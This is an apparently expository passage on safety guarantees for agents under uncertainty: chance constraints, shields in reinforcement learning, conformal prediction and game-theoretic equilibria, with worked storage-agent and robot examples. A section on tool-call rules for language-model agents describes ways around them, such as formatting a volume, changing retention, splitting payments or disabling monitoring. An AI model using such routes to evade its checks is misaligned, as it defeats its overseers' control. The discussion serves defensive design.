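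Almost-sure safety is the strictest of the four but the least sensitive to errors in the probabilities. If each check misses 40% of live volumes but the agent assumes 10%, the three-reading plan deletes a live volume with probability 0.0128, almost thirteen times the chance limit that it appears to meet. The almost-sure verdict is the same for both miss rates, because it depends only on whether a miss is possible. It can be wrong if the designer enters a zero for something that can happen, or if the program omits a possible state. Sheng and colleagues warn that such omissions can occur in planners that represent a belief by a sample of states. When the probability of "live" is 1/325, a sample of 100 states has a 73% chance of containing no live one.

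Under this requirement, the storage agent can delete something only if it has evidence that completely rules out "live", such as the word of an owner who never errs, or if it can undo the deletion. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) uses a chance constraint for a related reason. When random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no controller can guarantee that a vehicle stays out of the collision zone.

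### Averages that hide disasters

An expected-cost limit allows rare disasters if enough harmless runs offset them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives a simple example where an action has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The action meets an expected budget of 0.5, but half of all runs exceed that amount. Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023) point out in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* that limiting a robot's expected total consumption does not prevent its battery from running out between two charges. Discounting weakens the limit further because it shrinks later losses. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 50 at step 500 adds only 0.33 to the total.

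A limit on expected cost can sometimes bound the probability of a violation, although *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* concludes that it cannot. If every failure costs at least 50 and nothing is discounted, a budget of 0.15 implies a failure probability of at most 0.003. If the only cost is 1 for the first failure, the expected cost equals the failure probability. Bounding the probability this way becomes a problem when one budget covers harms of very different sizes.

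Ho and colleagues describe a less obvious problem, which they call "stochastic self-destruction", in which the agent knowingly breaks the limit. A rover can drive through tunnel A or tunnel B. Driving over rocks has a cost of 10, and the expected cost must not exceed 5. Tunnel B has no rocks, and tunnel A has them with probability 0.5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. The expected cost of driving through A is 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it reports none. The two reports are equally likely, so a policy of always taking A has an expected cost of exactly 5 and is allowed. In their simplified version of the problem, it is also the best policy, because A earns more reward. So in half of all runs, the sensor reports rocks in A and the rover still drives in, even though B is available.

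The storage agent does the same on a small scale. At the start, its two-reading plan has an expected damage of 0.1, within the budget of 0.15. But the agent deletes only in the 65% of runs that produce two quiet readings, and at that moment the expected damage is 50 ÷ 325, or 0.154, which is over the budget. To fix this, Ho and colleagues apply the limit at every history the agent might reach, adding the expected damage so far to the expected damage still to come. Under this rule, the storage agent needs a third reading before it can delete.

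Chance constraints have the same weakness. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) traces it to averaging over the observations the agent might receive. A limit of 0.0025 allows the two-reading plan because the risk is 0.002 at the outset, but the risk is 0.0031 when the agent deletes.

An agent can also exploit a risk limit by choosing its plan at random. If it picks the two-reading plan with probability 4/9 and the three-reading plan otherwise, its overall risk is exactly 0.001 and its expected reward is 0.14, compared with 0.095 if it always reads three times. The randomised policy is mathematically valid, but few owners of a storage volume would accept a random choice as a reason for checking less carefully.

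### Risk per step and risk per run

Limiting the risk of each decision does not guarantee a low risk over many decisions. Suppose the storage agent works through 500 independent volumes, with the same starting belief about each. If it uses the two-reading plan each time, the probability that it deletes at least one live volume is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or 63%. With three readings, the probability is still 9.5%.

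A designer can use Boole's inequality to limit the risk of failure over the whole run. The probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the individual failure probabilities, so a 1% limit divided equally among 500 volumes allows each a failure probability of 0.00002. Meeting that limit requires four quiet readings, and the four-reading plan is worth less than leaving the volume alone.

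However, dividing the risk equally is wasteful. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* sets a single limit on the total collision probability over T steps, so the planner can take more risk at some steps than at others. The storage agent could use the three-reading plan on 50 volumes, which uses up the 1%, and leave the other 450 alone. Its expected total reward would then be about 4.8.

Staying safe is harder when a run has no end. In *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) prove that in a model with finitely many states, an agent can stay safe forever with a probability above zero only if it can reach some state from which it could stay safe with probability 1. Otherwise it faces at least some fixed probability p of failure in every stretch of a certain length, so its probability of surviving k stretches is at most (1 − p)ᵏ,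 which falls towards zero as k grows. With a 1% risk of failure per day, for example, the agent has a 2.6% chance of surviving a year.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

In the table, leaving the volume alone is safe because the only possible harm is a wrong deletion. But many situations get worse if the agent waits. Ajdarów and colleagues assume that their battery-powered agent cannot go forever without using electricity, so it eventually runs out if it idles away from a charging station. They define a trap as a combination of belief support and battery level from which no policy is certain to reach the goal without running out. A safe agent has to avoid traps as well as keep its battery from running out, because once it enters a trap, no action can restore the guarantee of reaching the goal safely.

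The storage agent may be in a similar position if the disk is filling up. Suppose that whenever it does not delete the volume, there is a 0.5% chance that the disk fills and a service crashes. Doing nothing now has a failure probability of 0.005. The two-reading plan has a failure probability of 0.00375, with 0.002 from deleting a live volume and 0.00175 from a crash after the agent decides not to delete. Three readings give 0.0023 and four give 0.0024, so taking more than three readings increases the risk. No available plan is almost-surely safe, so the agent cannot use that requirement alone to choose among them, but it can still use a chance constraint.

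### How hard the requirements are to compute

The small storage example can be worked out by hand, but no known method is fast for every hidden-state problem. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that when the state is hidden and the number of steps is no larger than the size of the model, deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, though it may need exponential time. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Computer scientists widely expect that no fast general method exists for such problems, but one does exist if the agent can see the state.

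When a run has infinite or indefinite length and the agent has only probabilistic information about the state, no program can correctly determine, for every model, whether some policy's value exceeds a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, and a chance constraint on a run with no end poses a question of this kind. The question remains undecidable even when models are limited to seven states, five actions and no observations. With discounted rewards, a program can still approximate the best value arbitrarily closely, because distant rewards add little to the total. Without discounting, even approximation is undecidable in general.

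These results concern finding a policy for any possible model. Calculating the failure probability of a given finite-memory policy is routine, because fixing the policy turns the model into a Markov chain. A designer can therefore check whether a proposed policy meets a chance constraint even when no algorithm could find the best one.

Almost-sure safety is decidable even for endless runs, because it depends only on the belief support. A model with n states can produce infinitely many beliefs but has only 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports. An algorithm can list them all and remove every support that contains an unsafe state. It then removes any support from which every action might lead to a removed one, and repeats this until nothing changes. The agent can stay safe with certainty from any support that remains. In the basic storage example, the support {live, idle} remains because the agent can check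 the volume or leave it alone, although deleting the volume could lead to a removed support.

Chatterjee and colleagues classify this problem as EXPTIME-complete, which means that every algorithm for it takes time exponential in the size of the model in the worst case. A model with 100 states has about 10³⁰ supports. Deciding whether an agent can reach a goal with probability 1 is also EXPTIME-complete, but it is undecidable whether an agent can ensure with probability 1 that it visits bad states only finitely often. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) shows that this second question becomes decidable if the policy may use only finite memory, as any real agent must.

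Reaching a goal with probability 1 is different from reaching it with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Suppose the storage agent's goal is to delete a volume if it is idle and keep it if it is live. The agent can bring its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes by requiring more evidence before it decides, but noisy checks never get it to exactly 1. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) compares what an algorithm can decide about such goals in general and in models where every visited state has some chance of being revealed to the agent.

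| Question | Any POMDP | POMDP that sometimes reveals the state |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach the goal with probability 1? | Decidable | Decidable |
| Can it get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | Undecidable | Decidable |
| What, approximately, is its best probability? | Undecidable | Decidable |

If a reliable audit had even a 1% chance at each step of revealing the true state to the storage agent, the agent could wait for that to happen and then decide correctly with probability 1. This condition is demanding because the audit's result must never be wrong and must be possible in every state and after every action.

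### The list of unsafe states

All four requirements assume that someone has specified which states are unsafe or how much damage each one does. Suppose an idle volume holds the only copy of records that its owner must keep by law. No service uses the volume, so the model classes it as "idle", and a perfect check would confirm that. Each requirement would let the agent delete it. More observations would not help, because the model has no separate state for an idle volume whose data must be kept.

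*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a similar gap in learned models of an environment. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward yet differ in a fact the agent needs to choose a safe action. A model that keeps only what is useful for the task may discard that fact, and a planner using the model then cannot take it into account.

One reply is to define unsafe states by a general property instead of listing them. A rule against destroying data that exists nowhere else would cover the legal records, even if nobody had thought of them. But the model then has to represent whether another copy exists, and the agent needs a way to find out.

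A designer can also list the permitted cases and treat everything else as unsafe. If the storage agent may delete only volumes marked as temporary, an omission from the list usually wastes some disk space but loses no data. This approach is stronger when refusing does little harm. It still depends on correct labels, and it does not help when refusing is dangerous, such as when a disk is about to fill.

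The designer could instead reserve some probability for harms that the model leaves out. Suppose each deletion has a 0.0005 chance of destroying something valuable for a reason nobody has listed. The three-reading plan's total risk is then about 0.0005, which is within the chance limit of 0.001. If the reserved probability is 0.002, the total risk is about 0.0014 and the plan is forbidden. Whether the plan is allowed now depends on the reserved probability, which can't be calculated from the model. The designer would have to estimate it from the results of past deletions, and would need thousands of them to tell 0.0005 from 0.002.

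## Shields that block unsafe actions at run time

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. It has to try actions to find out what they do, and some will be unsafe. A shield is a component that blocks actions that could break a safety requirement. It runs separately from the part of the agent that pursues reward, so a designer can put one around a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

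*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in Communications of the ACM, distinguishes two shield designs. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-shield is easier to add to an existing agent, but it can slow learning if the agent credits the blocked action with the replacement's reward.

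### Building a shield

A shield for almost-sure safety depends only on the belief support, so the designer doesn't need to know any probabilities. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, work from a partial model, which lists the transitions and observations that are possible but not how likely they are. After action a and observation o, the shield replaces the old support B with

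B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(s′, a, o) > 0 }

The shield tracks the support of the agent's belief, which is the set of states the agent could be in, but not the probability of each state. Before the agent starts, an algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states to find the supports from which the agent can stay safe. At run time, the shield allows an action only if every support it could lead to is one of these.

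Suppose a robot moves on a grid of six squares with walls around it.

| Cell 1: plain floor | Cell 2: plain floor | Cell 3: marked floor |
|---|---|---|
| Pit | Goal | Wall |

The robot starts in cell 1 or cell 2, which look the same to its sensor. It can drive west, east or south. Each move takes it one cell in that direction, unless the wheels slip and it stays where it is. Driving south is safe in cell 2 but not in cell 1.

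| Belief support | Possible supports after west | After east | After south | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} or {3} | {1, 2}, {goal} or {pit} | West, east |
| {2} | {1, 2} | {2} or {3} | {2} or {goal} | All |
| {3} | {2} or {3} | {3} | {3} | All |

The robot can reach the goal by driving east until it sees the mark, then west until it sees plain floor. It must then be in cell 2, so the shield allows it to drive south. But the shield doesn't make the robot take this route, and would also allow it to drive west forever. Carr and colleagues prove that an agent will reach the goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying every allowed action and the shield also blocks dead ends. The proof puts no limit on how long this takes.

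### What the model has to get right

If the agent only has to avoid unsafe states, the partial model must include every transition that can happen, but it may also include some that never do. (One sentence in the paper reverses this condition, but the formal definition is correct.) If the agent must also reach a goal, the model has to list exactly the possible transitions, because an impossible transition might look like a route to the goal. The list of possible observations has to be correct in both cases.

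Suppose the designer of the grid robot forgets that its wheels can slip. According to the faulty model, a robot that drives east and still sees plain floor must have moved from cell 1 to cell 2, so the shield lets it drive south. If the two starting cells are equally likely and the wheels slip one time in ten, the robot is still in cell 1 with probability 1/11. Driving south then puts it in the pit about 8% of the time.

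A sensor fault can have the same effect. The robot tries to drive east but slips and stays in cell 1, and glare makes the sensor report a mark, so the shield updates the support to {3}. The robot then drives west into the wall, and the sensor reports plain floor. The shield updates the support to {2} and allows south, which leads from cell 1 to the pit.

An agent can detect some faults in its model at run time. If the robot had driven west from {1, 2} and then seen a mark, no state would have fitted the observation and the support would have been empty. An empty support proves that the model is wrong, and the agent can then switch to a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest braking or landing for a vehicle that has left the set of safe states. They point out that a shield can keep an agent out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

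Adding transitions to the model as a precaution can make the shield useless. Suppose the designer wrongly assumes that a robot driving west might slide two cells. Driving west from cell 3 then leads to {1, 2} instead of {2}, so the robot can never establish that it is in cell 2. The shield keeps the robot out of the pit, but never lets it drive south when it sees plain floor. If the requirement includes reaching the goal, no shield can satisfy it.

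### Learning with a shield and then without it

Carr and colleagues knew of no earlier work that combined shields with deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks, when the state is hidden. They used six simulated grid tasks. In Refuel, a rover must cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. In Obstacle, an agent that is unsure of its position must get past traps. The agent must avoid moving robots in Avoid and Evade, and catch one in Intercept. In Rocks, it collects valuable rocks and leaves dangerous ones. The models had between 37 and 5,976 states, and computing a shield took between 2 and 167 seconds.

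The table gives the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks, for REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Training condition | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

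Without a shield, the agent broke the safety requirement in 63% of its training episodes. The shielded agent never broke it, as expected from the proof, because the shield's model matched the simulator.

In the last two conditions, the agent trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes before the researchers began to remove it. According to the paper's abstract, agents remain safe after the shield is gone, but the table does not support this for sudden removal. An agent that has never been able to take an unsafe action has had no chance to learn that such actions are penalized. During gradual removal, the probability that the shield applied fell from 1 to 0, so the agent occasionally made a mistake and received the penalty. This worked far better, but some violations remained, and the agent had to act unsafely in order to learn, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a company's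 live storage.

Giving the agent better information did not replace the shield. Unshielded agents still made unsafe choices even when they received the belief support. In Obstacle, an unshielded agent that received its observation, the support and the shield's list of safe actions earned less reward than a shielded agent that received only the observation. This result resembles the belief-action gap in language models.

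Shields often sped up learning too, because an agent that does not crash has more chances to find the goal. In Obstacle, an agent choosing actions at random hit a trap after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. The benefit was smaller in Evade, where the shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the goal from about 1% to 8%. In Refuel, the unshielded agent did better when episodes were very short. It risked trying to reach its destination in under 13 steps, before the fuel ran out, while the shield kept sending the other agent back to recharge.

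### Shields inside a planner

An agent that plans instead of learning can also use a shield. Sheng and colleagues added shields to a Monte Carlo planner, which simulates thousands of possible futures from a sample of states and picks the action with the best average result. Their four variants combine two ways of computing the shield with two ways of applying it. The planner can use one "centralised" shield computed for the whole model, or a "factored" shield computed by splitting the model into parts. With either shield, "prior pruning" removes unsafe actions from the present decision only, before the simulations start, and "on-the-fly backtracking" also removes them inside the simulated futures.

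The table gives average total reward over ten runs for five of the nine test models. Reaching the target earns 1,000. A dash means the shield computation did not finish within an hour.

| Task | Unsafe visits per run, no shield | No shield | Centralised, pruning | Centralised, backtracking | Factored, pruning | Factored, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 82 states | 1.9 | 974 | 944 | 962 | 939 | 964 |
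| Refuel, 470 states | 40.0 | 742 | −262 | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel, 1,081 states | 192.1 | −199 | – | – | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks, 4,157 states | 0.7 | 1,001 | 493 | 1,021 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocks, 1.2 million states | 1.9 | 1,008 | – | – | −119 | 540 |

Every shielded run avoided unsafe states. But on the 470-state Refuel model, the agent with prior pruning averaged a reward of about −260, which suggests that it seldom or never reached the target. Pruning checks only the next action, so the planner still bases its estimates on simulated futures in which the agent later takes unsafe actions. As a result, the agent heads for rewards that the shield blocks it from collecting. Backtracking avoids this problem, and the agent earned more reward with backtracking than with pruning in almost every case.

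Shielding roughly doubled planning time on the smallest Rocks model, from 0.16 seconds per step to between 0.32 and 0.36. On Refuel, the planner was often faster with a shield because it had fewer branches to explore. No variant took longer than 1.5 seconds per step, and Sheng and colleagues describe the effect on planning time as negligible. The guarantee for prior pruning depends on a large enough sample of states, because a planner's sample can miss an unsafe state.

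### Splitting a large model

When an agent can see the state, the time to compute a shield grows only in proportion to the model's size, and Könighofer and colleagues report shields for models with billions of states. Hidden states make the task much harder because the number of supports can grow exponentially. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore divides the model into overlapping parts, such as the quarters of a grid. Each part includes the states just across its border, so its shield can recognise an unsafe exit. The agent may take an action only if the shields for all the parts allow it. The method is sound only if the parts together cover every state and each part includes any starting states that fall inside it.

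On an Obstacle grid with 257 states, splitting cut the computation from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. On an Intercept model with 49,235 states, computing a single shield had not finished after 100,000 seconds, while computing the split version took 4,601. The paper claims to handle environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than earlier methods. However, among the models whose full size it reports, the largest that needed splitting has only about five times as many states as the largest that did not.

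The paper also reports that agents without a shield committed 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards. These are exactly the figures from 2023, although the new paper describes four tasks instead of six, so it should not count as an independent replication of the unshielded result. Its new figures are for the split shields, which again allowed no violations. During learning, agents completed 75% of runs with split shields, 90% with a single shield and 25% with none. After learning, both kinds of shielded agent completed 95%.

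Splitting can also make a shield more cautious. In one grid that Sheng and colleagues analyse, a robot near a doorway can reach its goal safely by first backing into the neighbouring room. The room-by-room calculation misses this route, so it classifies the robot's position as unsafe.

### Allowing some risk

If no action is certain to be safe, a designer can set a risk threshold, ε, instead. The shield that Könighofer and colleagues describe allows an action if the agent, by acting as safely as possible afterwards, could still keep the probability of failure over the next h steps below ε. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone that could see its position, though wind might blow it off course. With ε at zero, the drone took a long way round a building. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, learned faster and earned more reward than a drone with no shield or a zero-risk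 shield.

The limit applies to what the agent could do next, so it does not bound the agent's actual risk over a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four decisions, each between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of failure. With a limit of 10%, the shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could take only safe actions afterwards. An agent that always takes the risky action fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. To enforce a chance constraint on the whole run, the shield would have to keep track of the risk already taken, which would make the shield harder to compute and more restrictive.

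### Moving people and conformal prediction

The shields described so far need a list of possible transitions, which nobody can write for a crowd of pedestrians. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to predict where each pedestrian will be over the next three steps, then adds a margin around each prediction based on how wrong recent predictions were. Any position too close to a pedestrian's possible location counts as unsafe, and the planner computes a new shield at every step.

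In the worked example, the margin is meant to cover the true error 95% of the time. The method sorts the last 30 errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position ⌈31 × (1 − λ)⌉ as the margin. With λ just under 0.05, that is the 30th, so the margin is the largest recent error, 0.736 grid cells. If the robot must stay 2 cells away from people, the shield treats every position within 2.736 cells of the prediction as unsafe.

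The method adjusts λ after each step:

new λ = old λ + α(δ − m)

Here δ is the target failure rate of 0.05, α is a small learning rate, and m is 1 if the last error exceeded its margin and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers λ, which tends to widen later margins. This lets the method adapt when people start to move differently, whereas the standard procedure described earlier relies on new cases resembling the old ones.

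The researchers tested the robot among recorded pedestrians from three datasets. The table gives the percentage of time the robot kept the required distance, here half a cell, in each dataset's most crowded setting.

| Dataset and number of pedestrians | No shield | Shield without margins | Shield with margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH, 65 | 87.2 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Hotel, 55 | 92.1 | 95.7 | 98.2 |
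| GC, 200 | 89.5 | 93.1 | 95.1 |

The version with margins met the 95% target in all nine settings. Planning took 0.35 seconds per step instead of 0.28. In the densest crowd, the robot needed 74 seconds to reach its destination, compared with 40 without a shield.

The guarantee is weaker than those of the earlier shields because it covers only the average share of steps that are safe. A robot could come too close to someone in 50 of 1,000 steps and still meet it. A chance constraint of 5% would require at least 95% of runs to contain no such step.

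The 95% figure also holds only in the limit of an endless run. After T steps, the proof guarantees an average of at least

1 − δ − (λ₀ + α) ÷ (αT)

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ. With the paper's α of 0.0008 and a λ₀ of 0.05, the last term is 63.5/T. For a run of 100 steps, the guaranteed share is only 31.5%, and for fewer than 67 steps the formula guarantees nothing. It takes 1,270 steps to guarantee 90%. The good results on shorter runs are therefore experimental evidence and do not follow from the proof.

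The proof also assumes that the robot has an allowed action at every step, which may not be true in a dense crowd. The test pedestrians were recordings, so they could not step aside for the robot or be startled by it.

### Rules for a language-model agent's tool calls

A designer can also put a post-shield between a language model and the tools it calls. The simplest kind is a program that reads the tool's name, the arguments and perhaps the log of earlier calls, then lets the call through, blocks it or asks a person. Unlike an instruction in the prompt, the program's rules apply whatever the model writes in its reasoning.

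Suppose the storage agent may delete a volume only if the log contains two quiet readings for it. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 volumes, 200 live and 800 idle, under this rule and some alternatives. The figures are averages calculated from the earlier probabilities, assuming the agent deletes every volume the check allows.

| Check before deletion | Live volumes deleted | Idle volumes deleted |
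|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 |
| Two quiet readings from independent checks | 2 | 648 |
| Two quiet readings from the same unchanged log | 20 | 720 |
| Approval from an owner who wrongly releases 1 in 20 live volumes | 10 | 800 |
| Almost-sure shield, with only noisy checks available | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows satisfy the same rule, but the third has ten times as many wrong deletions. The rule counts lines in a log, regardless of where the readings came from. The almost-sure shield avoids wrong deletions only by blocking every deletion, so a low violation rate means little without the completion rate.

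A rule about text can also miss other ways of doing the same damage. An agent that cannot call "delete" might format the volume or shorten its retention period so that another program deletes it overnight. A shield's model would include these transitions if the designer knew about them. A rule applied to one call at a time also does not check what the agent will be able to do next. It might let the agent switch off the monitoring that produces the readings, leaving no way to tell which volumes are live.

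Some rules apply to an agent's beliefs rather than to text. Sheng and colleagues describe a method by Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli in which experts write a rule template, for example that a robot should move fast only when it is confident that an aisle is clear. The method then uses records of the robot's past behaviour to set the threshold, such as a 7% limit on the probability of clutter. Such a rule accounts for uncertainty, but its threshold reflects what the robot usually did, which may not have been safe.

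A simple rule is enough when the agent's tool call contains all the information needed to judge it. If an agent must never send email outside the company, the program can check the recipient's address without estimating any hidden state. To enforce a limit on total spending, the program must also add up earlier payments, or the agent could get around the limit by splitting a large payment into smaller ones.

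For most software, nobody has a verified list of everything each command can do, so designers can't build a full shield. They can still move the check closer to the state it protects. For example, if the storage system blocks the erasure of any volume that a service has open, the protection does not depend on what the agent's log contains or which command the agent uses.

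## Acting at the same time as others

The shields for a single agent predict the next state from that agent's action and from chance. When agents act at the same time, each controls only its own part of the joint action (the combination of everyone's choices) and is uncertain about the rest.

More checking cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the storage agent has two quiet readings, so the probability that the volume is live is 1/325. If a deployment program attaches an idle volume at the moment of deletion 2% of the time, the probability of deleting something in use is about 2.3%. This is above the threshold of 1/51, or 1.96%, so the agent should leave the volume alone. A thousand more quiet readings would not bring the probability below 2%, because the program's choice comes after the readings.

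The deployment program does not react to the storage agent, so the agent can treat attachments as accidents that happen at a known rate. An opponent that adapts to the agent's habits is harder to plan for.

### A guarding game

A defender has one guard for two sites, and an attacker picks a site at the same moment the defender places the guard. If the chosen site is unguarded, the attacker gains 4 at site A or 1 at site B. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum.

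| Attacker's gain | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0 | 1 |
| Guard B | 4 | 0 |

If the defender always guards A, an attacker who notices will go to B and gain 1 every time. Always guarding B is worse, with a loss of 4. The defender can do better by choosing at random. If it guards A with probability p, an attack on A gains 4(1 − p) on average and an attack on B gains p. Raising p lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

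4(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 0.8

An attack on either site then gains 0.8. With p at 0.7 an attack on A would gain 1.2, and with p at 0.9 an attack on B would gain 0.9. The same calculation for the attacker gives a probability of only 0.2 for attacking A, the more valuable site, because the guard is usually there. This guarantees the attacker an average gain of 0.8 wherever the guard is, so no defence can reduce it further.

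Covering A 80% of the time is not enough if the attacker can predict where the defender will be. A guard who repeats a fixed cycle of four nights at A and one at B covers A 80% of the time, but an attacker who knows the cycle gains 1 on each of the first four nights and 4 on the fifth. The attacker's average gain is then 1.6 a night, compared with 1 if the guard never left A.

### Mixed strategies, equilibrium and exploitability

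A pure strategy chooses one action with certainty, and a mixed strategy gives a positive probability to at least two. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) defines a best response as a strategy with the highest expected payoff, given what the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can expect to gain by changing only their own strategy. In the guarding game's equilibrium, one player guards A with probability 0.8 and the other attacks it with probability 0.2.

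A fixed strategy's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent can gain against it than against an equilibrium strategy. Always guarding A has an exploitability of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Guarding each site half the time has an exploitability of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, because an attacker who always chose A would gain 2. Exploitability is easy to calculate here, but in a large game the calculation conventionally means working through the entire tree of possible moves, as Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) note in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*.

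In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy limits a player's average loss whatever the opponent does. The defender could publish the figure of 0.8 and be no worse off, as long as it kept each night's choice secret. But the strategy does not take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Against an attacker who always goes to A, it still loses 0.8 on average, while a defender who recognised the habit could guard A every night and lose nothing.

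The limit also depends on having the payoffs right. If site B is really worth 2, guarding A with probability 0.8 lets an attacker gain 1.6 by attacking B. The correct probability would be 2/3, which would limit the loss to 1.33.

### Finding an equilibrium through regret

Writing out equations for every possible strategy is impractical in games with hidden information and many moves, such as poker. Programs can instead approximate an equilibrium by simulating many rounds and tracking regret. The regret for an action is the payoff it would have earned minus the payoff of the action taken, with the other players' choices held fixed. In regret matching, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to that action's total regret so far, counting negative totals as zero.

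Suppose the defender begins with equal probabilities and happens to guard A while the attacker goes to B. The defender loses 1 and would have lost nothing at B, so the regret for B is 1. As no other action has positive regret, the defender guards B next time with certainty. The attacker now goes to A, the defender loses 4, and the regret for A is 4. The next probabilities are

guard A: 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, guard B: 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.2

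The match with the equilibrium is a coincidence. If the defender then guards A and the attacker goes to B, the totals become 4 and 2, and the probability of guarding A falls to 0.67.

Regret matching is risky against a live opponent. After the first round, the defender was certain to guard B, and an attacker who did the same arithmetic would have known it. Neller and Lanctot therefore use the method in self-play, where the program simulates both players, and average each player's strategies over all rounds. In a two-player zero-sum game, these two averages converge to an equilibrium.

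Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, extended this approach to games with hidden information. Their method, counterfactual regret minimisation, gives each player a set of probabilities for every information set, which is a group of positions that the player cannot tell apart. In poker, one information set contains all the hands an opponent might hold, given the player's own cards and the betting so far. Each iteration has five steps:

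1. For each action at an information set, calculate the average payoff if the player had steered the game to that set and taken that action there, with everyone otherwise following their current strategies.
2. Subtract the average payoff of the player's current mix of actions at that set. The result is the regret for the action.
3. Multiply the regret by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices would lead to the set, and add it to the action's running total.
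4. Use regret matching on the totals to set the probabilities for the next iteration. If no total is positive, make all actions equally likely.
5. Add the strategy just used to the running average, weighted by the probability that the player's own choices would lead to the set.

Step 3 leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the set because otherwise a player whose current strategy never raises would never learn what to do after a raise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same reason.

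Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets, so a program can reduce each one separately. After T iterations, the average regret is at most

Δ × |I| × √|A| ÷ √T

where Δ is the range of possible payoffs, |I| the player's number of information sets and |A| the largest number of actions at any of them. If both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by abandoning its average strategy. Reducing this bound by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many iterations. A later variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after each update and gives later strategies more weight. In practice its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T.

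The researchers tested their method on a two-player form of poker with just under 10¹⁸ positions. They grouped similar hands to get a smaller game with about 1.65 × 10¹² positions, and ran the method on it for 2 billion iterations. In that game, a perfect opponent could win only 0.0022 of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, compared with 0.75 against a player who always folds. They could not calculate the figure for the full game, where an opponent might exploit differences between hands that the smaller game treats as identical.

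### More than two players, and mixed motives

In a two-player zero-sum game, anything that hurts one player helps the other, so an opponent that cannot gain by changing its strategy also cannot do more harm by changing it. This reasoning does not hold when there is a third player.

In a simple game, three agents each choose heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, it pays 1 to each of them, and if all three agree, nobody pays. Everyone choosing at random is an equilibrium, with an average payoff of 0, and so is everyone choosing heads. But if the first agent chooses at random while the others choose heads, it is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 per round. Each agent is following a strategy from one of these equilibria, and the second and third agents did not need to conspire against the first.

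Equilibrium play can also fail two players whose interests partly coincide. In an example from Neller and Lanctot, Monica prefers a film and Gary prefers football, but both would rather go together than apart. If they go to the film together, Monica gets 2 and Gary gets 1. The payoffs are reversed if they go to the football together, and both get 0 if they go to different places. Going together to either place is an equilibrium, but if each follows the equilibrium they prefer, they end up apart. In a third equilibrium, each picks their own favourite with probability 2/3, and both expect only 2/3, which is less than the 1 either would get by joining the other at the other's favourite.

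A shared coin toss would give them 1.5 each. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which players act on outside signals and nobody gains by ignoring their own signal. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) states the link between low regret and Nash equilibrium only for zero-sum games. In any game, minimising a stronger form of regret leads to a correlated equilibrium, but this equilibrium may not be good for any particular player. Players have mixed motives in most encounters outside two-player contests, including the simulated crises researchers use to test whether language models escalate conflicts.

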